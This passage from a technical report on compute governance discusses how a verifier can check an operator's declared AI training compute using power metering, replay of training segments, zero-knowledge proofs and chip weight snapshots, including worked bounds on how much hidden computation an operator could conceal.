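A chip's power draw also depends on the numbers it multiplies, because some make more circuits switch. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) ran the same multiplication on an A100 with different values and found that power varied by up to 67%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites later experiments in which the values changed power by nearly 40%, and some of those tests were repeated on three other Nvidia chips.

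Fetching a number from memory can use far more energy than doing arithmetic with it. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates that an H100-class chip uses 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit operation and 11.68 picojoules to move one bit from its main memory. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as about 360 operations. If the chip processes one token at a time, it does only about two operations with each parameter it fetches, and uses about 94 picojoules per operation, including the fetch. If it processes 1,000 tokens together, each fetch serves all of them, and the total falls to about 0.6 picojoules per operation.

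Voltage is harder for the operator to control directly. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers requested a clock speed and the hardware set the voltage. A slower clock can allow a lower voltage, which reduces the energy used per operation. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't set the clock on the machines they used, so they estimated that voltage changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5, based on voltages that vary by 10% in either direction.

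Among the combinations measured on the A100, the most efficient used 0.786 picojoules per operation and the least efficient used 19.5, about 25 times as much. With 16-bit numbers alone, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. If a meter records 200 joules, a chip using 16-bit numbers could have done 9.1 × 10^13 operations at 2.19 picojoules each, or about twice as many at 1.10.

Operators can also get more work from the same power without trying to deceive anyone. *Chopper* (2025) compared two versions of a training program on eight AMD MI300X chips. Both versions used the same model and main calculations, but the newer one ran the chips at a 20% to 25% higher clock speed while drawing almost the same power.

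Many workloads can produce the same power reading, so the verifier cannot tell from the reading alone which one ran. The verifier can only work out the range of total computation consistent with that reading.

### From an energy reading to a limit

Kimpson and colleagues divide the energy that the meter records over some period into three parts:

E = rD + qH + O

- E is the total energy.
- D is the number of declared operations, and r is their average energy cost.
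- H is the number of hidden operations, and q is their average energy cost.
- O is overhead, such as the power an idle chip draws.

The meter gives the verifier E, and the declaration gives it D. The operator knows the rest.

If the operator is honest, H is zero. The verifier can calculate the highest reading an honest operator could produce by assuming the highest plausible cost per declared operation, r_max, and the highest plausible overhead, O_max. It raises no alarm as long as:

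E ≤ r_max × D + O_max

An unusually low reading doesn't raise an alarm, because hidden work can only add energy. Replacing E with its three parts and rearranging gives:

H ≤ [(r_max − r) × D + (O_max − O)] ÷ q

The operator can hide the most work when its declared operations, overhead and hidden operations all cost as little as possible. Each joule it saves on declared work is a joule it can spend on hidden work without setting off the alarm. The energy limit is therefore:

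H ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × D + (O_max − O_min)] ÷ q_min

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Let M be the number of operations the chip could do in the period if it ran at peak speed in the declared number format. The declared work takes up a share u of this capacity, so u = D ÷ M. If g is the peak speed of the hidden work's format divided by that of the declared format, the capacity limit is:

H ≤ g × (1 − u) × M

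Suppose the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and half the machine's capacity, so u is 0.5. The hidden work uses 8-bit integers, which the A100 can process twice as fast, so g is 2. The free half of the machine can then do 2 × 0.5 × M = M hidden operations, as many as the whole machine could do with 16-bit numbers.

Hidden work has to fit within both limits. Kimpson and colleagues use β (beta) for the largest amount of hidden work that fits, as a share of M. A β of 0.1 means the verifier can't rule out hidden work equal to a tenth of the machine's capacity in the declared format. β can be greater than 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format.

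Running more declared work gives the operator more energy use that can mask hidden computation, but leaves less chip time for that computation. The headline value of β assumes that the operator picks the share of declared work that lets it hide the most computation.

### What the A100 measurements show

Kimpson and colleagues found the range of r by multiplying large matrices in 60 combinations of number format, memory use and data. Their main result uses only the range for 16-bit numbers, because they assumed the verifier could confirm that the declared work used that format.

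They measured overhead in several states, from a cold chip that had run nothing to one that had just finished heavy work. To find q_min, they ran a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second window, added different amounts of hidden work, and measured how much the total energy rose. This is better than dividing total energy by total operations, because the chip draws its idle power whether or not it does hidden work.

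| Quantity | Value on the A100 |
|---|---|
| Cost of a declared 16-bit operation, r | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules |
| Overhead power | 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a range of 41.2 watts |
| Lowest cost of a hidden 8-bit operation, q_min | 0.51 picojoules |
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers | 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second |
| Speed ratio, g | 2 |

At peak speed, the chip does M = 3.12 × 10^15 16-bit operations in ten seconds. Suppose declared work uses half of that capacity, or 1.56 × 10^15 operations. The highest and lowest energy per operation differ by 1.09 picojoules, which leaves about 1,700 joules that could power hidden work, and the uncertainty about overhead adds another 412. At 0.51 picojoules each, that is enough energy for 4.1 × 10^15 hidden operations, or 1.33M. But the chip only has time for M operations, so the operator can hide at most M.

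An operator can hide slightly more computation by declaring slightly less. The worst case occurs when declared work uses 42% of the machine. Both limits then equal 1.16M, so β is 1.16.

The 1.16 figure is an upper bound. It assumes that the operator can minimize the energy used for declared work, overhead and hidden work all at once, which nobody has shown a real chip can do. It also assumes the speeds Nvidia publishes. With the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues reached, the bound falls to 0.91.

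They also tested how much work they could hide in practice by running pairs of ten-second jobs that contained the same declared work and used nearly the same energy. One job was honest, and the other used data that took less energy to process, which left energy for hidden 8-bit work. In one set of tests, the two kinds of job used 1,291 and 1,279 joules on average, although one contained hidden work equal to 19% of the machine's capacity. The most hidden work that passed the energy check was 41% of capacity, in a test where declared work filled only 21.6%. When the verifier also knows the declared format, the true worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

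This test proves that a large number of operations can go undetected in energy readings, but not that someone could hide that much useful training. The hidden operations used about 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. In a separate experiment, part of a real language model used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation while processing text. At that rate, the energy that was enough for hidden operations to use 41% of the machine's capacity would be enough for only about 9%.

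### What would bring the limit down

Kimpson and colleagues then added observations and restrictions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place.

| Added observation or restriction | What it changes | β |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter, with the declared number format confirmed | Starting point | 1.16 |
| The verifier observes clock speed and memory use | Narrows the range of r, by an unmeasured amount | Not calculated |
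| The verifier re-runs the declared work and measures its energy cost | Uncertainty about r falls from 1.09 to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| Hidden work must cost at least as much as the measured language-model work | q_min rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| The chip can't have the overhead of a cold, unused chip | Overhead range falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work with its real data removes most of the uncertainty about how much energy it uses. The remaining uncertainty of 0.05 picojoules allows for differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed this figure after finding that results from three more A100s agreed to within 2% to 3%. For chips from different manufacturers, they suggest 0.2 picojoules, which would raise β from 0.34 to about 0.54.

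This step also depends on knowing the operator's clock speed. Otherwise, the operator could run the declared work at a lower voltage than the verifier did and spend the saved energy on hidden work, leaving β at about 1. An antenna near the chips might pick up the clock, since circuits give off radio waves at their switching frequency. The verifier could then look up the voltage for that clock speed. But Kimpson and colleagues say no method of observing or fixing the clock speed is ready to use.

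The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from an assumption about the cheat and requires no new measurement of the operator's chips. Ignoring operations on zeros is reasonable because they compute nothing, but the 2.53 picojoules comes from two arrangements of one layer of one model, and Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful work uses that much energy. If a verifier made this assumption without re-running the declared work, the same formula would give a β of about 0.40, a big improvement on 1.16 for a verifier that can't yet observe the clock.

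In the last row of the table, about 70% of the remaining β of 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead. A trusted instrument that measured overhead directly could cut β to 0.030.

Kimpson and colleagues also consider a verifier who knows that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers. This would lower the starting figure from 1.16 to 0.66, because the hidden work would use more energy and run more slowly. They argue that this assumption is realistic because 8-bit integers aren't a viable way to train a frontier model from scratch.

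This argument is weaker for newer chips. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens using a 4-bit format that still allows fractions. The model's results were close to those of one trained with 8-bit numbers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300*, Nvidia's B200 can process 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones, so g would be 4. If energy use were the same as on the A100, β would rise to about 1.56. Nobody has made the same energy measurements on a B200, so this is only a rough estimate.

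These limits are shares of capacity, so the amount an operator can hide grows with the number of chips and the length of the run. Measuring for longer averages out random errors in the meter, but it doesn't show how much energy each operation used. The 29,000 chips in the running example could do about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at peak speed. If the A100 results applied to them, a β of 0.059 would leave room for 1.5 × 10^25 hidden operations, which is above the EU's threshold.

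The operator in that example reports 30% utilisation instead of 40%, so it hides 10% of the machine's capacity. With declared work at 30%, the energy limit is about 0.90 if the verifier knows only the format and 0.29 after the verifier re-runs the work, and both are too high to expose the lie. With the restriction on hidden work, the limit falls to about 0.06, so the hidden 10% would raise an alarm.

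### What if the meter is wrong?

The calculation assumes that the meter's errors are random and average out to zero. A meter that always reads too low would break this assumption, and measuring for longer would not correct the error. If an A100 draws 400 watts and the meter reads 5% low, the missing 20 watts could power hidden 8-bit operations equal to about 13% of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

The verifier also can't rely on the chip's built-in power sensor, even if nobody has tampered with it. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that the sensors on the A100 and H100 measure power during only 25% of the running time, so they can miss large changes during the rest. Kimpson and colleagues used the A100's own energy counter, which is reasonable in a laboratory where nobody is cheating, but they recommend repeating the measurements with a meter on the power supply.

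The verifier's meter may be some distance from the chips. In their study of data-centre power, Kimpson and colleagues expected meters added to existing buildings to sit on the supply to a rack or the whole facility. A meter there also measures power used for cooling and lost in the power equipment, which widens the range of plausible overhead. The β figures are for one chip, and nobody has yet worked out equivalent figures for a facility where the operator can divide declared work among thousands of chips.

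*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) reviews the batteries that smooth a data centre's power draw. These batteries can also make the meter reading differ from the power the chips are using, because they can supply energy stored before the verifier started measuring. This could badly distort a ten-second reading, but the stored energy would make little difference to the total over 100 days.

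Smoothing the power draw with meaningless arithmetic is a bigger problem because it can continue for the whole run. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a system in which this arithmetic draws up to 800 watts on each Nvidia GB200 chip. If the verifier counts this as overhead, it has to allow for far more than the 41.2 watts of uncertainty on the A100. The operator could then replace some of the meaningless arithmetic with hidden work and stay within the allowance. If the operator instead declares the arithmetic as work, the verifier has to confirm that it ran.

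A power meter is better suited to simpler questions, such as whether a data centre contains undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking for them by comparing the data centre's power draw with what its declared chips should use. The verifier doesn't need to know how much energy each operation takes, but still needs to know how heavily the declared chips are being used.

### What if the declared work never ran?

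The whole calculation also assumes that the operator really did the declared work. If it didn't, all the energy and chip time set aside for that work becomes available for something else. The energy limit rises to:

H ≤ [r_max × D + (O_max − O_min)] ÷ q_min

If the operator runs none of the declared work, the whole machine is free for hidden work, and the capacity limit rises to g × M. With the A100 values, an operator that declared work filling 41% of the machine could instead run hidden 8-bit work for the entire period, performing 2M operations without the energy reading raising an alarm.

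The error is greatest when declared work fills the machine. Then u is 1 and the original formula gives a β of 0, meaning there is no room for hidden work. But the operator could declare a permitted run that fills the machine and carry out a forbidden run of the same size instead. If both runs use the same number format and the same energy per operation, even a perfect meter's reading will match the declaration, and β will be 0 even though all the work was hidden.

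A high energy reading doesn't prove that the declared work ran, since chips can draw hundreds of watts doing arithmetic that nobody uses. Running the declared work just to measure how much energy it uses doesn't prove it either, because the verifier can take that measurement even if the operator never ran the job. The verifier needs evidence of the work itself, such as results that match the operator's when part of the work is re-run.

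## Can a declared training run be re-run or proved?

Training updates a model's weights many times. Each update is computed from the current weights, the next batch of data and the training settings. If the operator records all three, a verifier can repeat some of the updates and check whether they produce the weights the operator reported. The operator could also use this record to generate a cryptographic proof, which would let the verifier check the arithmetic without seeing the model.

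### Re-running segments

The training transcript that Shavit describes contains the settings (including the random seed), the training data in the order it was used, and a series of checkpoints. Checkpoints are complete copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, and each should also include the optimiser's state.

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, which in the running example means 29,000 chips for another 100 days. So the verifier repeats only some segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next:

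1. The operator hands over the transcript, or hashes of it, with a checkpoint after every k updates.
2. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, as they should before any training.
3. The verifier picks some segments.
4. For each one, it loads the first checkpoint and trains on the recorded data for k updates.
5. It compares the weights it gets with the operator's next checkpoint.

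Suppose the transcript has 10,000 segments and the verifier repeats 100 of them at random. That takes 1% of the original computation, or 290 chips for 100 days. If 5% of the segments are false, the verifier has a 99.4% chance of picking at least one of them. If only 10 of the 10,000 are false, the chance falls to about 10%.

Re-running also tests the declared compute total. The checkpoints show how many parameters the model has, and the verifier can count the operations in each segment it repeats. If an operator left a quarter of the updates out of its transcript, training on the declared data would fail to reproduce some of its checkpoints. Storing the checkpoints is a burden, though. A checkpoint of a trillion 16-bit parameters takes 2 terabytes, so 10,000 of them need 20 petabytes, even without the optimiser's state.

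### How close is close enough?

Two honest repetitions of the same segment usually end with slightly different weights, so the verifier has to accept small differences. It accepts a segment if:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

W is the operator's checkpoint at the end of the segment, and W′ is the verifier's result. The bars stand for the distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. The tolerance, ε (epsilon), depends on how noisy the hardware is and how many updates the segment contains.

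The tolerance has to be larger than the differences that hardware produces in honest runs, and a false segment that stays within it will pass. Checking more segments doesn't help, because if every false segment ends within ε of the right answer, even a verifier that repeats all 10,000 will find nothing wrong. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) makes this argument about AI workflows in general. It has the parties fix the tolerance when they commit to the work, so that nobody can adjust it later to suit the result.

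The allowance also resets with each segment, because the verifier always begins from the operator's own checkpoint. An error in one segment therefore doesn't count against the next, and small differences that are each within the allowance could add up to a very different model. Shorter segments permit a smaller allowance, because the noise has less time to grow, but they need more checkpoints.

Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of check, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model, reasoning that a thief would have the final weights but no record of the training that produced them. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that later researchers showed people could forge transcripts that passed the check. *SEDULity* (2025), a proof-of-learning scheme for blockchains,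 inserts pseudo-random numbers into the training to prevent people from stealing a model or reusing an old one.

### When the cheat knows the true run

An operator that lies about its compute is much better placed to forge a training transcript than a model thief, because it carried out the real training and has a true transcript to work from. It may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than the training cost. A thief would have little reason to do that, since training a model honestly would cost less, but a government might pay double to hide a forbidden run.

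Shavit calls the resulting problem proof-of-training-transcript. A solution would have to meet three conditions:

- The verifier almost always accepts an honest transcript.
- Checking takes no more than some amount of time, J.
- Nobody can produce a passing transcript with substantially different data or settings in less than some amount of time, F, except with a small probability.

The verifier wants J to be small and F to be large enough to make cheating impractical. Shavit left finding such a method to future work and warned that it might take a long time, since even the easier proof-of-learning problem had only rules of thumb and no proven solution.

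Forgery would be harder in the meantime if the operator had to commit to its settings and data order before training starts, by giving the verifier a hash of them. The operator doesn't yet know what weights the training will produce, so it can't work backwards from them to a more innocent-looking history. This suits ordinary pre-training, where the data exist in advance, but not reinforcement learning, where the model learns from attempts at a task that it makes during training.

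The operator must also generate the run's starting weights from a short seed, using a public formula. The verifier can then run the formula to confirm that the run started from scratch. Without this rule, an operator could report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. Fine-tuning legitimately starts from trained weights, so in that case the verifier would also want the transcript of the earlier run.

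Shavit also thinks secrecy helps the verifier, because the operator has to commit to its transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will apply, and the verifier can build up a private collection of tests. As with secret classifiers, this suits a national regulator better than a treaty.

Whoever runs the tests must not leak the operator's data and weights. Shavit proposes using a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The operator first gives the verifier only hashes of the training transcript, and later loads the transcript itself into the cluster. The cluster checks that the transcript matches the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments and reports whether they passed.

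Rival states may never agree on a chip they both trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system meant to work without one. The operator's data centre would house at least three small clusters, so that the operator, the verifier and a third party each have one they trust. Every cluster repeats the work, and no result leaves the building unless their outputs match. The system withholds the operator's claimed result from the chips doing the heavy arithmetic, so a compromised chip can't simply return it. But the clusters have to use different hardware and still produce the same output, which is difficult because rounding can differ between them.

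### Why the same training gives different weights

If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The same three numbers can therefore give different totals depending on the order in which the computer adds them.

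AI chips keep more digits, but they have the same problem billions of times. A chip divides a large sum among thousands of parallel threads and combines their partial results. Different chip models divide the work differently. Even on one chip, some programs add each partial result as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on which thread finishes first. Tiny differences grow during training because each update builds on the previous one.

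Srivastava and colleagues trained the same image classifier on three models of Nvidia chip, using the same software, seed and data order, with the software's deterministic settings on. Each chip model gave repeatable results, but the three trained classifiers differed, with accuracy ranging from 89.9% to 90.7%.

One solution is to train at a higher precision than the final model needs. The software rounds each layer's result back to the lower precision, which removes most of the differences between chips' results. A few values lie almost exactly halfway between two rounded numbers, so one chip can round them up while another rounds them down. The trainer logs which way it rounded these values, and the auditor copies those choices.

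With the log, every pair of chip models produced exactly the same weights, both for the classifier (23 million parameters) and for fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 (117 million). The auditor can therefore compare hashes without allowing a tolerance. The auditor arranges the hashes of all the checkpoints in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it, so the top hash covers the whole run. If the two sides' top hashes differ, they work down the tree to the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about 17 comparisons for 100,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only one short interval of training to decide who is right.

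This approach is called "optimistic" because the client assumes the training was honest unless an auditor challenges it. With the prototype, the trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding log for GPT-2 came to about 20 megabytes per training step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes to save the weights. Nearly all of the log was unnecessary because the auditor needed to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, out of roughly 90 million or more, but nobody could predict which ones.

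This method faces several obstacles at frontier scale. The auditor repeats the whole training run, although it could presumably apply the same method to a sample of segments. The researchers didn't test training spread across many chips. The higher precision that the method needs could also slow training. Based on figures from Kimpson and colleagues, the A100's peak speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is one-sixteenth of its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. A frontier developer could avoid most of that slowdown only if its chips kept multiplying 16-bit numbers and used the extra precision just for the sums.

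The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes different approaches in later systems. Verde fixes the order of every operation, so different chips produce identical results. TAO lets each chip work normally and sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation. It sets these tolerances by combining mathematical limits on rounding error with measurements from permitted hardware. Separate tolerances should leave less room for false results than one tolerance for a whole segment, but some room remains. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by using whole numbers, but so far covers only inference.

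### Could a whole fleet replay its work?

Making chips add in a fixed order slows them down, and estimates of how much vary widely. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) cites a speed loss of up to 37.9% for one step of training, the backward pass through the model's attention layers, which relate each token to the others. It also cites slowdowns ranging from 20% to a factor of 2.1 for software that gives the same answer however many requests the chip handles together.

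The slowdown for training as a whole is smaller, because attention is only part of the work. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured it on a 7-billion-parameter language model using eight H100s. Exact repeatability added 1.6% to the time per step for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for texts of 8,192. Those figures are for one way of dividing a model among chips. Another common way, which splits each layer across the chips in a server, has no efficient repeatable version yet. The repeatable settings available for it cut communication speed between chips by 64% to 89%, and the researchers think the better of them could add 6% to 10% to the step time.

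Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that verifying inference may not require slowing it down. In tests with ordinary, unmodified software, a model gave exactly the same output every time as long as the chip model, software versions, number format, division of work among chips and number of requests in the batch stayed the same. The exceptions were a few programs that add results in whatever order they arrive. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator would have to log one extra number each time it ran the model.

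A verifier wouldn't even need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers, and it predicted every bit of a 4-billion-parameter model's calculations. The program is slow, but a verifier that checks only a small sample can tolerate that. An exact match is also stronger evidence than an approximate one, because rounding errors are characteristic of the hardware and software that produced them.

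Cankaya's system overview also relies on this kind of replay for training, which drew a serious objection in 2026. Exact replay works only if every component is repeatable: the training framework, mathematical libraries, communication software, compiler, custom programs and data pipeline. Some operations have no repeatable version. Much of the code belongs to vendors, so the operator can't fix it, and any update may break repeatability unnoticed. An operator would have to freeze its software or keep testing it indefinitely. On this view, Cankaya has shown that replay works for one model's inference, but requiring it for every training run in a fleet would mean re-engineering almost everything.

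Under the proposal, the operator must record its software versions but can still change them. Modern training software can already fix its random seeds and run many libraries in a repeatable mode. The measurements on eight H100s suggest that the overhead could be tolerable for a developer's few largest runs, which already get the most engineering attention.

The objection is much stronger for the developer's other work. A verifier who finds a fragment of a model on a chip can't tell from the fragment whether it came from a large run or a small one. Shavit's design therefore needs a transcript for every run on the chips the verifier samples, including unfinished experiments. Verifiers may have to accept approximate replay for most of these runs.

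Hardware faults are another problem for exact matching. Chips make undetected errors about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, according to figures that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite. The example run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, so an honest operator should expect between 700 and 7,000 such errors. If they fell at random across 10,000 segments, between 7% and 50% of the segments would contain at least one and might fail an exact comparison. The verifier would need a way to tell these faults from tampering. Repeating single steps would help isolate the error, but a dishonest operator could still blame a false step on a faulty chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

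### Proving the arithmetic without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a calculation gives a certain result without seeing the private numbers that went into it. For training, the operator would first publish hashes of its data, starting weights and final weights. It would then prove that it knows data and weights matching those hashes, and that the stated training procedure produces the final weights from the data and starting weights. The verifier would learn almost nothing else, and it wouldn't need a trusted cluster because it would never handle the secret data.

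Producing such a proof takes far more computation than the calculation itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Srivastava and colleagues and the *System overview* give these times for earlier systems:

| Calculation proved | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One output from a small version of GPT-2 | 81 million | About 1 hour on 128 processor cores |
| One forward pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds on one A100 |
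| One LoRA fine-tuning update | 13 billion | About 250 seconds on an A100 |
| One training step of an image classifier, on 16 images | 10 million | 22 minutes |

At 803 seconds per 2,048 tokens, proving only the forward passes for 17 trillion tokens would take a single A100 about 210,000 years, and 29,000 A100s more than seven years. Both figures are for a model with about one-eightieth as many parameters as the one in the running example. Baker and colleagues estimated that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times more expensive.

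These systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips perform, because their mathematics requires exact whole numbers and the model has to be converted to that form first. A verifier would learn that the converted model gives a certain result, which isn't quite what the operator declared. Most of these systems also reveal the model's design, because it determines the structure of the proof.

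Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think both problems belong to the existing methods and could be avoided. They propose a design for the pre-training of dense models that proves only randomly chosen parts of the run:

1. Before training, the operator publishes a hash that covers the model's design, the data and the starting weights.
2. The auditor picks some of the data at random. The operator trains on it for one step and proves that the step followed the committed design.
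3. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step. A separate device hashes the traffic between servers, so the evidence doesn't all come from the operator.
4. The auditor picks a step, after the hashes for it are fixed. The operator loads the saved weights, repeats the step on its own chips and proves that randomly chosen numbers in it are correct and match the earlier hashes.

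Step 4 needs exact repeatability, because the hashes won't match if even one bit differs. The proof follows the chip's actual rounding rules. It reveals the model's number of layers and approximate size, but the rest of the design stays secret.

The researchers expect sampling to reduce the work of proving a step by a factor of about 82,000. To check the multiplication of two large matrices, the auditor checks a random sample of 4,605 entries in the answer. If 1% of all the entries are wrong, the chance of missing every wrong one is about 1 in 10^20. The chance of finding at least one is still 99% if 0.1% of the entries are wrong, but falls to 37% if only 0.01% are.

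The most useful part of the design for verifying declared training compute is a running total of operations. The operator commits in advance to a maximum number of FLOP. The proof of each step adds that step's operations to the total and fails if the total exceeds the maximum. If the operator trained a larger model than it declared, the weights would have the wrong shape, and a single check of the committed weights could expose this.

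If the operator used more data than it declared, some of the steps would contain data missing from the committed set. Suppose it used α times as much. The chance that Q random checks of the training data expose it is:

detection probability = 1 − α^(−Q)

In the running example, the operator trained on 17 trillion tokens but declared 12.5 trillion, so α is 1.36. Fifteen checks would catch this 99% of the time. If the operator instead left whole steps out of the record, the count of exchanges between servers would be too high for the steps recorded.

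The estimated costs are low. For a $100 million run of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the researchers estimate an added cost of 2% to 10% during training, mostly to make the run exactly repeatable. Proving one complete step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost about $14,000. A mixture of about 10,600 challenges, nearly all much smaller than a full step, would cost about $326,000, or a third of a percent of the budget. Checking only the compute total could cost as little as $15,000 to $25,000.

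Nobody has built the system, and most of these figures are calculated. The slowdown from repeatability was measured, but on a model with less than a fiftieth as many parameters. Most importantly, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the number formats that chips use. The researchers call this their highest-risk milestone and say they would have to redesign the protocol if it fails. They think a deployable proof of concept could take about 36 months, or until mid-2029 counting from June 2026.

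The design also leaves out much of what frontier developers now do. It doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, because the operator can't specify in advance which parts of the network each token will use, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. The researchers think the design could be extended to these cases without starting again. They chose dense pre-training because it is the simplest case and because pre-training is still the largest part of training compute, but a rule that counts all the computation behind a model would require verifying the rest too.

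### Counting work without identifying it

Proof-of-useful-work takes less computation to check, but it proves much less. It comes from cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, in which computers show how much work they have done by solving hash puzzles like the one Monfared and colleagues used to time chips. The guesses computers make to solve these puzzles have no other use. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) replaces them with the multiplication of large grids of numbers, which AI chips have to do anyway. Each piece of a multiplication works like a lottery ticket, and a verifier can estimate the total work from the number of winners.

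The paper estimates that these multiplications usually make up at least half of the computation in training, and often 70% to 80%. The rest of the computation produces no lottery tickets, and an operator can also leave multiplications out of the lottery. The number of winning tickets therefore gives only a rough minimum for the work the chips did. Kimpson and colleagues likewise describe such schemes as giving only a lower bound on the declared work.

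A lower bound cannot rule out that an operator has understated its compute. If the operator declares 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, proof that it did at least that many is consistent with its having done 10^26. The method is more relevant to an operator that declares work it never did, since somebody has to do the arithmetic to win the tickets.

Even then, the verifier doesn't learn what the arithmetic was for. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) examines Pearl, a working system that uses this method. Pearl's software checks that the numbers are in the right range, that the hashes are consistent and that the multiplication is correct. It doesn't check whether the grids came from an AI model, so random numbers would also pass. A verifier could use the result to confirm that a chip was busy, but would need a transcript to connect the work with the declared run.

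### A true proof and a second run

Even if the hardest problems were solved and an operator could prove a declared training run perfectly, the proof would not show whether the operator had done other large runs. Suppose the operator proves that it trained a model with exactly 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The data, weights and proof for that run would be the same whether or not the operator also trained a second model with 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 chips in another building.

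The second run could even have happened on the declared chips. If the operator had 29,000 of them for 100 days, the declared run accounts for 30% of their peak capacity. The proof doesn't cover the other 70%. Some of that is ordinary idle time, but a transcript of one job can't show how much. Re-running the job narrows the range of energy it could have used, so power meter readings can put a tighter limit on how much hidden work those chips did, but not on work done by chips the meter doesn't cover.

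Shavit encourages responsible companies to publish hashed transcripts of their large runs, but acknowledges that this wouldn't prove they hadn't trained other models in secret. Proofs of declared runs can help a verifier find undeclared ones if the verifier has independent evidence to compare them with, such as weight snapshots from randomly sampled chips or hashes of network traffic. A snapshot that matches none of the declared runs would suggest that the operator left one out.

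## How can a verifier know that no chips or runs were left out?

Even a perfect proof of the declared run doesn't show whether the operator also did undeclared work, so the verifier has to search for it. A search that finds nothing is evidence that nothing was left out only if it would probably have detected any undeclared work.

A declaration's accuracy is easier to check than its completeness because the verifier has a specific claim to test. If re-running a segment of training gives the wrong weights, the declaration is false. When checking for undeclared runs, the verifier can only say how large a run would have to be for the checks to probably find it.

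### Searching known chips for undeclared runs

The weights in a chip's memory are a trace of whatever it is training. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split the weights into pieces called shards and give each chip one. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware save a snapshot of its shard from time to time:

1. At a random moment, the firmware briefly pauses the chip, copies the shard to the operator's storage and calculates a hash of it.
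2. The hash stays in memory that only the firmware can write to, or the chip signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.
3. The operator later gives the verifier the hashes, along with a hashed training transcript for each one.
4. The verifier inspects a random sample of chips to make sure that the operator reported all their hashes.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times because an operator that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. A shard of the weights contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on the data and settings of the run that produced them, so a shard from a hidden run is very unlikely to also fit a declared one. The verifier can re-run part of the declared run's transcript to test whether it leads to that shard.

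An inspector can visit the data centre, or the operator can remove a server's storage drives and send the server to a neutral site. The inspector checks the chip's serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering with the logging. Checking the serial number confirms that the operator still has the chip and hasn't secretly resold it.

The verifier doesn't need to inspect every chip, because a large run leaves snapshots on thousands of them. Shavit's formula gives the number to inspect:

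s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (T_m ÷ T)

q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the desired probability of catching the run.
- q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and holds a snapshot of it. (Shavit writes this out in full, without a separate symbol.)
- H is the size of the run in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day.
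- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the operator owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.
- T_m is the length of a monitoring period in days.

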